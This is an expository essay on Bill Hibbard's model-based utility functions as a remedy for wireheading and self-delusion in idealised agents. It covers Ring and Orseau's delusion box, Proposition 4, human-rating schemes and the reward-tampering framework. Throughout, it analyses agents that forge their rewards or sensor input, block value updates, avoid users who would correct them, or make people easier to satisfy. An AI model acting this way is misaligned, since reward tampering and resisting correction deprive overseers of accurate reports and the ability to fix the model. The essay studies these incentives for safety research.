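# Hibbard's model-based utility functions as an answer to self-delusion and wireheading

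## Why agents that value their observations deceive themselves

Wireheading means obtaining a signal of success directly, without the success that the signal normally indicates. The word goes back to experiments on rats. *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (Olds and Milner, 1954) showed that rats would work to deliver small electric currents to certain parts of their own brains. James Olds and Peter Milner found this by accident. According to *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain* (Norgren, 2015), Olds was a psychologist new to brain surgery, and the electrode in his first rat missed the midbrain and ended up well forward of it. Olds put the rat on a table top and switched the current on from time to time, and the rat kept returning to wherever it had been when the current came on. Milner then built a box with a bar that let rats switch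 on the current themselves.

Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, recorded rats pressing the pedal up to 7,000 times an hour. One rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and resumed at the same rate. To reach the pedal, well-fed rats crossed a grid that shocked their feet, and they put up with far more pain than rats that had gone a day without food would accept for a meal. Rats with electrodes further forward in the brain did slow down over a long session. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard, in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), describes later experiments in which rats chose stimulation over food to the point of starvation. In an ordinary rat the reward signal accompanies eating and other things that are good for rats, but the wire supplies the signal without them.

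Researchers in artificial intelligence call it wireheading when a machine gets control of its own measure of success. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau put the problem into mathematical form and argued that several natural kinds of agent would falsify their own observations if they could. Hibbard and others call this self-delusion. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012), Hibbard proposed to remedy it by computing an agent's utility from the model of the world that the agent has learned.

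### The agent and its values

The agents in this debate are mathematical idealisations. Time runs in steps. At each step the agent sends an action a to its environment and receives an observation o in return. The whole sequence so far, h = (a₁, o₁, …, aₜ, oₜ), is the agent's interaction history, and |h| is the number of steps in it. The designer supplies a utility function u, a rule that gives every possible history a number between 0 and 1, and the agent tries to make that number high over time. In Hibbard's notation, two equations define how it judges a possible future:

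vₜ(h) = w(|h| − t) · u(h) + maxₐ vₜ(ha)

vₜ(ha) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) · vₜ(hao)

Here t is the present step and h is an imagined continuation of the agent's actual history. The string ha is h followed by action a, and hao is ha followed by observation o. The discount function w sets how much weight the agent gives to utility that arrives |h| − t steps from now. The term ρ(o | ha) is the probability the agent assigns to observing o after ha. The second equation averages over everything the agent might observe after an action, and the first adds the utility of the history reached to the value of the best action from there. Each equation uses the other, so the calculation extends into the future for as long as the weights w allow. The agent takes the action with the highest value.

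The probabilities come from the agent's beliefs about which computer program best describes its environment. The agent starts with a prior probability for each candidate program and drops the candidates whose output conflicts with what it has observed. AIXI, an agent that Marcus Hutter defined and proved optimal but uncomputable, is the special case in which shorter programs get a higher prior and utility is a reward signal. Hibbard points out that Ring and Orseau's argument holds for any ρ, not only AIXI's.

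The utility function u takes as its input a history h of the agent's actions and observations. If u depends only on the observations, the state of the world can affect utility only through them. The simplest example is a reinforcement-learning agent. Each of its observations includes a reward r between 0 and 1, and u(h) is the latest reward. Such an agent values two futures equally if they deliver the same rewards at the same times, even if it earned the rewards in one and forged them in the other.

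*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) gives the example of a chess program that gets reward 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. This is enough to make a moderately intelligent program try to win, but a sufficiently intelligent one will realise that it can modify its sensors to always report the maximum reward.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau modelled this possibility with an imaginary device, the delusion box. They split the environment into an inner environment, which is the world the designer cares about, and a box that sits between that world and the agent's senses. The inner environment sends out an observation oₑ, and the agent receives o = d(oₑ), where d is a function from observations to observations. Each of the agent's actions consists of an ordinary action for the inner environment and a program for the box, so the agent itself writes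 d. At the start, d is the identity function and the box changes nothing.

The agent does not know in advance that its actions have these two components. It has to discover the box by exploring, and P(DB) is the probability it currently assigns to the box's existence. The box represents any shortcut of this kind, such as a robot reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of agents like AIXI, contains a concrete version. Its agent moves around a grid on which one tile lets it modify its own sensors, so that every later reward reads as the largest number the program can handle, about 10¹⁶.

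When does a reinforcement-learning agent use the box? Suppose it programs the box to report a reward of 1 at every step. If the box exists, the agent gets 1 per step. If the box does not exist, the agent gets some ordinary reward, which cannot be below 0. Its expected reward per step is therefore at least

P(DB) · 1 + (1 − P(DB)) · 0 = P(DB).

Now suppose the agent leaves the box alone. Write r̄ for the average reward it then expects if there is a box. For the case where there is no box, Ring and Orseau grant the agent the best result imaginable, a reward of 1 at every step. Its expected reward per step is then at most

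P(DB) · r̄ + (1 − P(DB)) · 1 = 1 − P(DB) · (1 − r̄).

The agent will use the box once the lower bound on using it exceeds the upper bound on leaving it alone, that is, once P(DB) > 1 − P(DB) · (1 − r̄). Collecting the P(DB) terms on one side gives P(DB) · (2 − r̄) > 1, and so

P(DB) > 1/(2 − r̄).

An agent that earns 0.5 per step honestly has a threshold of 1/1.5, or 2/3. If it thinks the box exists with probability 0.7, using the box is worth at least 0.7 and abstaining is worth at most 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.65. An agent that already earns 0.9 honestly needs stronger evidence, because its threshold is about 0.91. But the threshold is below 1 whenever r̄ is, so strong enough evidence that the box exists will always lead the agent to use it.

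The formula gives the latest point at which the agent switches, because the assumption about worlds without a box is generous. If the agent expected 0.5 per step in those worlds too, any probability above 0.5 would be enough to make it switch.

The growth of P(DB) is the part of the argument most open to question. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to make this probability high enough for the argument to hold. An agent that stopped exploring early might never find the box, and they don't estimate how long finding it would take. Still, a designer would hardly want to rely on the agent's ignorance, especially if the agent was built to learn well.

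### Goals, predictions and knowledge

Ring and Orseau examined three more agents to see whether the problem was specific to agents that seek rewards. These agents differ from the reinforcement-learning agent only in their utility functions and in how they weight the future.

| Agent | Utility | Weight on future steps | Uses the box? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The latest reward | Equal for the next m steps | Yes |
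| Goal-seeking | 1 at the step when its observations satisfy the goal, otherwise 0 | Halves with each step | Yes |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 when it predicts its next observation correctly, otherwise 0 | Equal for the next m steps | Yes |
| Knowledge-seeking | −ρ(h), so improbable histories score higher | Only the step m steps ahead | Not consistently |

The goal-seeking agent can reach its goal only once and prefers to reach it soon. Its weakness is that it judges success only by its observations. Suppose that the shortest string of observations that would pass its test is n steps long, while reaching the goal without the delusion box takes k steps. The agent expects at least P(DB) · 2⁻ⁿ with the box and at most 2⁻ᵏ without it, so it will use the box if P(DB) exceeds 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ. The box loses this advantage only when k = n. If three forged observations can replace ten steps of real work, the threshold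 is 1/128, so the agent would try to use a box that it thought less than one per cent likely to exist.

The box appeals to a prediction-seeking agent because it can emit a perfectly regular stream, which is easy to predict. Ring and Orseau's argument relies on the fact that a predictor makes more mistakes before settling on an explanation when that explanation has a lower prior probability. The hypothesis that the environment contains a box somewhere is true in many possible worlds, so it has a higher prior than the full description of the true world, which is only one of them. The agent will therefore become convinced that the box exists while it is still making errors about everything else, and from then on it can predict better by using the box to shut everything else out.

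These agents differ in how much of their observations they must falsify to delude themselves. The reinforcement-learning agent needs to overwrite only the reward and can leave the rest of each observation intact. Ring and Orseau compare it to a drug user who can still reason and take in the world. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace the observations themselves, so they lose their information about the real environment.

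The knowledge-seeking agent is nearly the reverse of the prediction-seeking one. It values histories that it considered improbable, because a surprising observation rules out many of the environments it had thought possible. (Its utility is negative, outside the usual range of 0 to 1, but only the ordering of histories matters here.) The agent learns little from a box that runs the agent's own program. The output may help confirm that a box exists, but the agent needs observations from the inner environment to tell apart the many possible worlds that contain one, and the box blocks those observations.

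This result is less secure than the others. Ring and Orseau argue it for an idealised agent that already knows the true environment, and say only that they expect the learning version to behave similarly. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* adds the condition that the box cannot generate all observations at random with equal probability. A box that emitted pure noise would keep surprising the agent without teaching it anything, and an agent that scores itself by improbability could not distinguish that surprise from knowledge.

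Ring and Orseau called their results "statements" supported by "arguments", and reserved the words "theorem" and "proof" for more rigorous work. Hibbard likewise describes the arguments as formally written but incomplete as proofs. The argument about the reinforcement-learning agent seems hard to reject if one accepts the assumption about exploration, since the rest is a few lines of arithmetic. The arguments about the prediction-seeking and knowledge-seeking agents rely more on intuition about what the agents would come to believe. Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent might be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, including when the environment can rewrite the agent's code.

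### Dewey's value learners

Daniel Dewey reached a related conclusion in *Learning What to Value* (2011), observing that reinforcement learning can only produce agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward, which is not a goal people have. As Hibbard summarises the argument, such agents will alter their environments to get reward whether or not they achieve what their designers intended. This problem is wider than the delusion box because it can arise without self-deception. An agent that seized the button its trainer uses to give reward would receive real reward and still see the world accurately.

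Dewey's alternative was an agent that is uncertain about what it should value. It has a set of candidate utility functions U and a rule P(U | h) for how probable each one is, given the history. It scores a possible future history by averaging over the candidates:

Σ_U P(U | h) · U(h).

The forum post *Value learners & wireheading* illustrates this with a drone that has to deliver a sandwich and does not know whether the customer is at home or at work. If the drone considers both equally likely, flying straight to either place scores 0.5. If it first finds out where the customer is, the probabilities in the formula shift to match, and the delivery scores 1, minus a small penalty for checking. The drone therefore checks first, because the formula uses the probabilities that will hold at the end of each imagined future, after the agent has learned what it can.

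This design removes the crudest form of wireheading, because there is no reward number to overwrite. The designer's rule alone determines which utility function a given history supports. But the averaged score is still a function of the history, as the same post notes, so the agent is back in the original framework. The outcome now depends on the evidence rule, which Dewey left to the designer and which is easy to get wrong. Everitt and Hutter warn that agents that infer their utility function from human behaviour, at least in the most straightforward designs, may have reason to tamper with their senses so that the evidence favours a utility function that is easy to satisfy. *Value learners & wireheading* suggests testing designs in which people supply the evidence by asking whether pressing a button that rewrites human brains would raise the agent's expected utility.

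A solution must let designers choose the agent's goal while giving the agent no reason to use the box. In reinforcement learning, a trainer can reward anything, but the agent will choose to use the box. The knowledge-seeking agent may well leave the box alone, but its goal is fixed by definition, so designers cannot ask it to win at chess or look after a patient unless doing so happens to be informative. Hibbard therefore set it aside as too specialised to be a model for the agents people would want to build.

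## Hibbard's 2012 proposal and its two worked examples

Hibbard took the idea for such a design from his own motives. As he wrote the paper, his dogs were out of sight. He was confident that they were in the kitchen, and because he could not hear them, he believed that they were resting. He cared about their happiness and judged them to be reasonably happy, based on a mental model he had built from past observations. If he watched a film that evening, he would know that what he saw and heard was make-believe and would not revise his model of the real world. Because he wanted the dogs to be well, he had reason to avoid any delusion that would stop him knowing how they were.

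A film cannot make the dogs any happier in his estimation, and losing track of them would make him worse at looking after them. These are separate points, and both reappear in the mathematics, where it matters a good deal which one the result depends on.

### From history to model to utility

Hibbard computes utility in two steps. The agent first finds the program q that best explains its history h:

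λ(h) = argmax_q P(h | q) · ρ(q)

P(h | q) is the probability that q would have produced the observations in h in response to the agent's actions. The prior ρ(q) is 2 to the power −|q|, where |q| is the length of q in bits, so each extra bit halves the prior. By Bayes' theorem, the product P(h | q)ρ(q) is proportional to the probability of q given h, so λ(h) is the most probable program given h.

In Hibbard's illustration, a program emits 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, whatever the agent does. It produces the observations 1, 0, 1 with probability 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. A second program that lists 1, 0, 1 would produce them with probability 1. But if the second program is three bits longer, its prior is an eighth as large. Multiplying each program's probability of producing the observations by its relative prior gives 0.128 for the first and 0.125 for the second, so the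 first is narrowly preferred.

Hibbard's agent models its environment with a single program, which may itself contain chance, whereas Ring and Orseau's agents spread their belief over many programs. He has in mind models such as dynamic Bayesian networks, sets of variables whose values at each step depend, deterministically or by chance, on values at the step before. In a follow-up paper, *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, Hibbard proves that the agent can find the best such program in finite time. A program that merely lists the whole history reproduces it with probability 1. Any longer program has a lower prior and cannot give the history a higher probability, so the agent needs to check only the programs up to that length. The proof shows only that the search is possible in principle, because a history of any substantial size would leave far too many programs to check.

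The program λ(h) has internal states, which stand for the parts of the world that the agent does not observe directly. Write z for one possible history of those states. The agent's second step is to score each z and average the scores:

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, λ(h)) · u(h, z)

Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.9 that the dogs are resting in the kitchen, which has utility 0.8, and 0.1 that they are out on the road, which has utility 0.1. The utility of the history is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. The agent uses this number in the same value equations as any other utility and chooses its actions as before. When it scores an imagined future, it uses the model it learned from its real past.

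Designers cannot refer to the states of a model the agent has not learned yet, so they write a specification, a description that the agent matches to something in its model once it has one. The agent therefore needs a training period. Until some step M, it follows a training utility function that makes it explore, and then it switches to its mature, model-based one. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* suggests using the knowledge-seeking agent's utility function for training, although the model-based design is meant to replace that agent. Designers might choose M from experience with similar environments, or the agent might switch once its model predicts well enough. In the real world the agent should keep learning, so Hibbard suggests mixing the two functions or alternating between them.

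Utility must depend on actions as well as observations, because the same observation can mean different things. An agent learns something about the world when it sees "true" on a sensor it has left alone, but not when it has just written "true" into that sensor itself. Only the record of its actions distinguishes the two cases. Hibbard sees no conflict with Ring and Orseau's results, because their reward-seeking and goal-seeking agents compute utility from observations alone.

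### Guessing a hidden variable

The main example is a world with three true-or-false variables, s, r and v. With 1 for true and 0 for false, they change at each step as follows:

- s becomes 1 if exactly one of the old r and v was 1, and otherwise 0. With probability 0.01 it comes out the opposite way.
- r takes the old value of s.
- v takes the old value of r.

The agent has two sensors, o and p. Normally o shows s and p shows v, and neither shows r. Each action consists of four bits. The bit a is a guess, and b is an override switch: when b is 1, the sensors show whatever the agent has put in its other two bits, c and d. These three bits make up the delusion box. Nothing the agent does affects s, r or v. As long as s does not flip, the variables usually run through a cycle of seven steps:

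| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s (shown by o) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| r (hidden) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| v (shown by p) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The exception is the state in which all three are 0, which lasts until a flip ends it.

During training the agent has to work out that there is a hidden variable. Two bits have only four combinations, so they cannot track the position in a cycle of seven. Also, if the agent switches the override on for a few steps and then off, the sensors usually resume the cycle at the point it would have reached by then, so something other than the sensors must have been tracking the position. Hibbard wrote a short program to test 1,458 candidate models of the simplest kind that could work, and only the true rules reproduced the sequence. The agent is very likely, but not certain, to learn these rules.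 For instance, the random flips might coincide with steps on which the agent set a to 1, and it could then learn a connection that does not exist.

The mature utility function is 1 when a equals "the environment variable that is not observed" in o or p, and 0 otherwise. In the learned model, that variable is r. Neither sensor shows r at the step when the agent guesses it, so the agent's utility is the probability, given its model and history, that the guess is right. Hibbard proves that an agent with this model and utility function will leave the override off, because it expects to estimate r less accurately with the override on.

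His proof gives the direction of the effect but not its size, so the figures in the rest of this example are calculated here from his equations. An agent that leaves its sensors alone scores 1 at every step, because r copies the previous value of s, which the agent has already observed through o. (*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* gives 0.99, but the copying is deterministic.) After one blind step, the agent has to predict s instead of reading it, and its next score falls to 0.99.

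With longer blindness the flips accumulate. The three rules together make each s the exclusive-or of its values two and three steps earlier, apart from flips. A single flip therefore echoes through later values of s in the repeating pattern 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, where a 1 marks a step at which the flip reverses s. After k blind steps, let n be the number of ones in the first k terms of the pattern. Then n of the possible flips would affect the current s, and the agent's guess is right if an even number of them happened. The probability of that is

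(1 + 0.98ⁿ)/2.

| Blind steps (k) | Flips that matter (n) | Next score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.980 |
| 7 | 4 | 0.961 |
| 70 | 40 | 0.723 |

The score tends to 0.5, the expected score for a coin toss. But a single look at s brings the next score back to 1, so an agent that is blind for seven steps in a row loses only about 0.19 points in total, out of a possible 7. This small penalty deters the agent only because the box offers no benefit to offset it.

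A different agent in the same world, with the same model, has a utility of 1 whenever o shows "true". In the long run the world spends equal time in each of the eight combinations of s, r and v, and s is true in half of them, so without the override this agent averages 0.5. If it sets b and c to 1, it scores 1 at every step. Even if it understands the hidden variables perfectly and knows that the override changes only its own sensors, it will still use the override. So an accurate model of the world does not prevent self-delusion unless the agent's utility refers to the world in that model.

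### Predicting a visible variable

In Hibbard's other example, the agent can observe the variable that matters, s. The single sensor o shows s unless the agent overrides the sensor. Two hidden variables act as a counter, so s takes a new random value every fourth step and keeps it in between. The agent scores 1 when its guess at one step equals s at the next.

Hibbard calculates an average of 0.875 for the sighted agent, because it predicts three steps in four correctly and has an even chance on the other. With the override permanently on, the average falls to 0.5. The 0.875 figure assumes that the agent has seen the current s before it guesses the next one. In Hibbard's framework the action comes before the observation, so the agent is predicting two steps ahead and its average would be 0.75, which is still higher than 0.5.

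Hibbard's figure of 0.5 applies to an agent that never observes s. Once the agent in his example has learned the counter, it knows when s will change, so it needs to observe s only once after each change. It could leave the override on for the other three of every four steps without losing anything.

### No gain, and sometimes a loss

Hibbard's explanation combines two claims that need different support. The first is that the agent gains nothing from the delusion box. A model that represents the box accurately predicts that it will alter the agent's observations but not the world, and the utility function depends only on the world. In the main example, the rules for s, r and v do not contain b, c or d, so the agent cannot make r match its guess by writing to its sensors.

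The other claim, that using the box brings a loss, depends on what the agent could have done with the information. As London and Mohseni (2025) describe in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, under broad conditions, evidence cannot lower a rational agent's expected utility if observing it does not itself reduce utility. One condition is that the agent's acts do not influence the states it is uncertain about, which holds in both of Hibbard's examples. So looking cannot lower these agents' expected utility, but it helps only if something the agent might see would change what it does.

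Hibbard makes a stronger general claim, that agents with model-based utility need to sharpen the probabilities in the utility sum and so must keep observing. But sharper probabilities raise expected utility only if the agent can use them to choose a better action. Suppose the agent thinks r is 1 with probability 0.7. Under Hibbard's utility function, observing r raises its expected utility from 0.7 to 1, because it can then match its guess to what it saw. If its utility were instead the value of r, which it cannot influence, it would have a 0.7 chance of finding a 1 and a 0.3 chance of finding a 0, so observing r would leave its expected utility at 0.7.

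Agents of other designs can face the same loss. According to *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), an ordinary reward-seeking agent that shares its observations with its reward function also has some reason to keep them accurate, since it may need the information they carry. But such an agent could also gain reward by forging them, an incentive that Hibbard's proposal removes.

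The distinction matters most in a deterministic world. If s never flipped in the main example, an agent that had learned the rules could calculate r forever without observing it, and would score 1 with the override on or off. Hibbard acknowledges that once an agent has an accurate model of such a world, its utility function values continued observation no more highly than not observing. The agent would have no reason to use or avoid the box, so a trivial advantage, such as the energy saved by switching off a camera, could lead it to choose the box.

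In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard answers that the real universe is fundamentally stochastic, so no agent will ever predict it perfectly. A real agent would therefore probably have some use for its senses, but some of its observations may still be useless. For example, the world with the four-step counter is also random, yet three out of four observations there are worthless. Designers who want an agent to keep watching something would have to make sure that what it sees can affect its choices.

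### How far the examples reach

Hibbard says he demonstrates the idea with examples and does not prove it for any broad class of agents. His proof about the override covers one agent with one learned model. He also proves, under certain assumptions, that an agent will not rewrite its own utility function, but that result applies to agents of any kind. In both examples the agent can only guess at the world, so neither tests a choice between changing something and making it look changed, which a cleaning robot might face. The no-gain argument should carry over to such a task, because a good model would predict that the room is still dirty even if the picture shows it clean, but the examples do not test this.

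Hibbard defends the proposal by introspection in a short note from the following year, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), where he explains why he does not become a methamphetamine addict. He predicts from his model of the world that addiction would change his motives, so that he would stop valuing his health and the people close to him. He counts this as a bad outcome because he cares about them now. The analogy is loose, because the drug changes what a person wants, while the delusion box changes what an agent observes. But both the example and the proposal involve judging a possible future by its effect on what one cares about now.

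Hibbard also concedes in the note that a model-based utility function needs an accurate model, but argues that agents with inaccurate models will fail in much simpler ways than wireheading. For example, if he mistook a pistol on the table for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself in the head while trying to dry his hair.

That is fair about models in general, but an agent could have a model that is good enough for everyday purposes and still wrong about the box. Suppose the agent that predicts the visible variable switched the override on during training but never switched it off. It would have no evidence that s carries on unchanged behind the sensor, and might learn a model in which the override changes s itself. Its mature utility function would then favour the override, because the agent could write the value it had guessed and expect to score 1 at every step, compared with Hibbard's 0.875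 for honest prediction.

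## What must stay fixed when the agent evaluates its future

An agent that doesn't tamper with its senses could still raise its score by replacing its utility function with one that is easier to satisfy, or by arranging to learn a model in which things look better than they are. If it serves people, it could also change what they want. Hibbard worked through these possibilities between 2012 and 2015, and his first remedy for each was to hold something fixed while the agent evaluates its possible futures.

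### The utility function

Suppose a chess-playing agent could rewrite its program so that every position counted as a win. Under the new utility function, the resulting future would have the highest possible utility. But the agent would stop trying to win and would lose most of its games, so that future has low utility under its present function. An agent that uses its present function to evaluate the change therefore has no reason to make it.

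Hibbard turned this reasoning into a proof, which he labelled Proposition 4. At each step his agent chooses both an action and the policy that it will follow from then on. A policy is a rule that takes a history and returns another such pair, so it can include plans to change itself again later. The value of following policy π from history h is

v(π, h) = u(h) + γ · v(π′, ha′)

v(π, ha) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) · v(π, hao)

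Here a′ and π′ are the action and the next policy that π selects after h, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The policy π* always selects the pair with the highest value. The same u appears throughout, so the agent applies its present utility function even to futures in which it would have a different one.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that, after some history, switching from π* to a different policy π′ has strictly higher value than keeping π*. Then π′ must have a higher value than π* after some observation. Both policies get the same utility at that point, so π′ can have a higher value only if it selects a better pair next than π* does. But π* selects the best pair by definition. So no switch is a strict improvement, and the agent keeps its policy and its utility function.

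The proof needs three assumptions:

- **The discount factor is constant.** An agent that cared equally about the next ten steps and not at all about the eleventh would have different priorities tomorrow, when today's eleventh step came into range. It might then want to tie its later self's hands.
- **Nothing in the environment can read or alter the agent's program.** Otherwise someone could overwrite the utility function, or offer the agent a reward for changing it.
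- **The agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement.** If it broke ties at random, it could drift into a different policy that scored equally well.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* adds that the agent must have enough computing power to work out the equations.

The result holds for any utility function, so a reinforcement-learning agent would also keep its own and go on forging its rewards. It also means that under Hibbard's proposal, an agent that starts out valuing the state of the world will not adopt a utility function that makes the delusion box attractive.

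### The model

Under Proposition 4, the agent never changes its policy, but it can still improve its predictions. Hibbard argues that the agent cannot judge a new model by looking ahead, because it would have to use the old model to do so. It has to test models against the history it has already recorded. Learning is therefore built into the agent's design rather than left to the agent's choice.

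If its model will change, should the agent score an imagined future with today's model or the one it would have learned by then? The later model would rest on more evidence, which seems to be an advantage, but the agent's own actions help determine what that evidence will be.

In an example that is not Hibbard's, a cleaning robot gets utility 1 for each step on which the kitchen is clean. In its most probable model, the kitchen is dirty. This model is three times as probable as a second model in which the kitchen is clean. The robot can look through a faulty camera that shows the wrong picture one time in five, so if the kitchen is dirty, there is a 0.2 chance that the camera will show it clean. That picture is four times as likely under the second model (0.8 against 0.2), so seeing it would make the second model the robot's most probable one.

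Suppose the robot scores each future with the model it would learn in that future. It then expects 0.2 per step if it looks once through the faulty camera and never checks again, and 0 if it leaves the camera alone. If cleaning is slow or likely to fail, using the camera may score higher than cleaning, even though the kitchen stays just as dirty. A robot that scores both futures with its present model expects 0 from each, so it has to clean the kitchen to do better.

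This robot would not fool itself by rigging the camera to always show a clean kitchen. Its present model would predict that picture with certainty, so seeing the picture would be no evidence against the model. But a real agent could only approximate the search for the best model, which might make it easier to fool.

In his first paper, Hibbard used the same letter h for the agent's actual history and for the futures it scores, so it was unclear which model the agent should use. The follow-up, *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, separates them. The agent learns a model q₀ = λ(h₀) from its actual history h₀ and uses that model to score every future h′ that continues from h₀. New observations in h′ still count, because they change the probabilities of the model's internal states. For example, an agent whose model leaves the kitchen's state uncertain can still conclude from a good camera's picture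 that the kitchen is dirty. But the agent cannot raise its score by planning to learn a different model. As real time passes, it adds to h₀ and learns a new q₀, perhaps at every step.

### The people the agent serves

The same paper applies this idea to human values. Hibbard doubts that people can write their values down accurately, so he wants the agent to learn them. He proposes two stages. In the first, a system learns a model of the world, including the people in it, but takes no actions. Separate agents of about human ability talk to the people while it watches. The learning system has no reason to distort its model, because its score depends only on how well the model fits a completed history.

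In the second stage, an agent that does act questions the simulated people in the model to predict how people would rate each possible future from 0 to 1. The utility of a future is the average rating, adjusted so that raising a low rating counts for more than raising a high one.

Hibbard saw that if the agent evaluated each future by asking the simulated people in it how they like it, it would have a motive to make people easier to satisfy. If better medical care would raise a patient's rating from 0.5 to 0.7, but brain surgery would make the patient rate everything at 1, the agent would choose the surgery. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* he admits that his first proposal, from 2001, had this flaw. It would have rewarded machines for the happiness they recognised in people's faces, voices and body language.

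Hibbard's remedy is to have people as they are now rate the future. The agent runs two copies of its model, one set in the present and one in the imagined future. A simulated person from the present explores the future by sight and sound, then rates it. If today's patient would rate life after the surgery at 0.05, the agent chooses medical care instead. Hibbard concedes that imagining a future differs from living in it.

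Hibbard also fixes the list of people whose ratings count, so that the agent gains nothing by creating new people who are easy to please. The book adds a rule that a person who has died counts as 0 in the average, because excluding the dead could lead the agent to cause the deaths of people who give low ratings.

The drawback of fixing the agent's values is that they go out of date. Hibbard asks whether anyone would want today's world run according to the prejudices of past centuries. *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* leaves open whether the agent should periodically update its list of people and their values, while the book concludes that it must. Proposition 4 does not cover an agent that does this, because the proof assumes that the agent uses its current utility function to decide whether to change that function. These updates would happen whether or not the current function favoured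 them.

### Updates the agent would want to stop

The updates also give the agent a reason to block them. Suppose people today would rate a future full of motorways at 0.9 and one full of parks at 0.4, and the agent predicts that in ten years people will prefer parks. After the update it would build parks, which score only 0.4 by its present function. If it could disable the update, it would keep building motorways and score 0.9. The chess program kept its utility function for the same reason, but here the designers wanted the change.

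*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* calls this an inconsistency between the agent's utility function and its definition. It can arise even if nobody's values change, because a better model of the world also changes the utility function computed from it, and the agent may prefer its current one. Similarly, an agent that has to maximise utility within certain constraints has a reason to remove them. In MIRI's 2015 interview *Bill Hibbard on Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard made the general point that if designers give a utility-maximising agent a special action that does not itself maximise utility, the agent may choose to remove that action.

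Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, studied one case of this, an agent that acquires its values over time. Its current values can affect how willing it is to learn new ones and how likely it is to manipulate the learning process. Armstrong reports a full solution for agents that hold probability distributions over utility functions, but warns that this may be too restrictive.

Hibbard's own solution is a self-modelling agent, which he describes in the book and in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* (2015). For each past action in its record, the agent adds up the discounted utility that followed, using the utility function as it stood just before the action. It learns to predict these totals and takes the action with the highest predicted total. Because the utility function changed over the period recorded, the agent learns to predict the results of the whole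 updating procedure. Updating is then part of what the agent values, so it should have no reason to stop updating.

But this brings back the motive to change people, because their later ratings count again. The book therefore adds a filter. For the outcomes that followed a past action, the agent compares the ratings people gave afterwards with the ratings they would have given before the action. If the later ratings are higher, the action may have made people easier to please, so the agent gives that action a value of 0. In the strictest version, a higher rating at any later time disqualifies an action. Looser versions use the average difference or its trend.

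The strict filter seems to reject too much. If an agent taught people to enjoy music, they would rate later concerts more highly, and the filter would reject the lessons along with the brain surgery.

Hibbard does not claim to prove that the self-modelling agent will keep to its designers' intentions. Proposition 4 does not apply to it, because it has limited computing power, learns values from experience instead of calculating them forward, and sometimes acts at random. It also runs on hardware that the environment can damage. He suggests estimating the probability that such an agent will depart from those intentions and finding ways to reduce it.

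### Tampering with the reward and with its input

Tom Everitt, Marcus Hutter, Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna brought these problems into a single framework in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. Their agents get reward from a reward function, a program that turns information about the world into a number. An agent can tamper with the function itself, for instance by forging a software update that makes it always return the maximum. It can also tamper with the function's input, as a self-driving car might by exploiting a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived. The car's reward function would then work correctly, but on false information. The delusion box is input tampering, while Proposition 4 is about changes to the function.

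Their running example is a grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its task is to collect diamonds. In the version about function tampering, two tiles hold the rewards for rocks and diamonds, and stepping on a tile switches its value between +1 and −1. The reward function wrongly rewards rocks at the start, but the user corrects it when the agent passes them. An ordinary reward-seeking agent sets both values to +1 and collects both rocks and diamonds.

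An agent that scores all futures with its current reward function has no use for those tiles. If it takes its own future changes into account, it foresees that meeting the user would turn it into a diamond collector. That is bad by its current reward function, so it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. If it plans as though it will always act on its current function, it does not avoid the user, and the user can correct it.

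In the version about input tampering, the agent sees only four tiles at a time, and its reward depends on how many diamonds it sees in the goal area. Each visit to a special tile adds a fake diamond that stays in its view as it moves, like a picture taped to a camera lens. To get the most reward, it covers all four visible tiles with fake diamonds and then goes to the goal area.

Everitt and his colleagues credit Hibbard with a solution to this, which they call belief-based rewards. The reward function takes as input the agent's belief state, an internal summary of its history that it uses to predict what comes next. In the example, the agent starts with a clear view and can get it back, because trying to add a fifth fake removes them all. To predict what it would see after that, the agent has to keep track of the real diamonds. It therefore has reason to include their positions in its belief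 state, and a reward function that reads those positions correctly will not be affected by the fakes.

However, the predictive model that produces the belief states may itself change, through further training or through tampering. The same belief state might then stand for something different. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* draws two conclusions:

- **Claim 12:** An agent that takes its own future changes into account may have a reason to preserve its present predictive model.
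- **Claim 13:** An agent that plans as though its model will not change has no reason to influence the model.

The argument uses diagrams in which arrows show what can affect what. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if a path of arrows runs from one of its actions, through that thing, to its reward. The first case has such a path because an action now can affect the future model, which affects later actions and therefore the reward. In the second case, the agent plans as though its present model will choose the later actions, so there is no such path. A path shows only that a motive is possible, which is why Claim 12 is worded with "may".

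Both claims assume that the reward function is fixed and that the model is private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. The agent in Claim 13 must also plan as though its later selves will not treat changes in the model as information about the world. The framework assumes clear time steps and well-defined channels for actions and observations.

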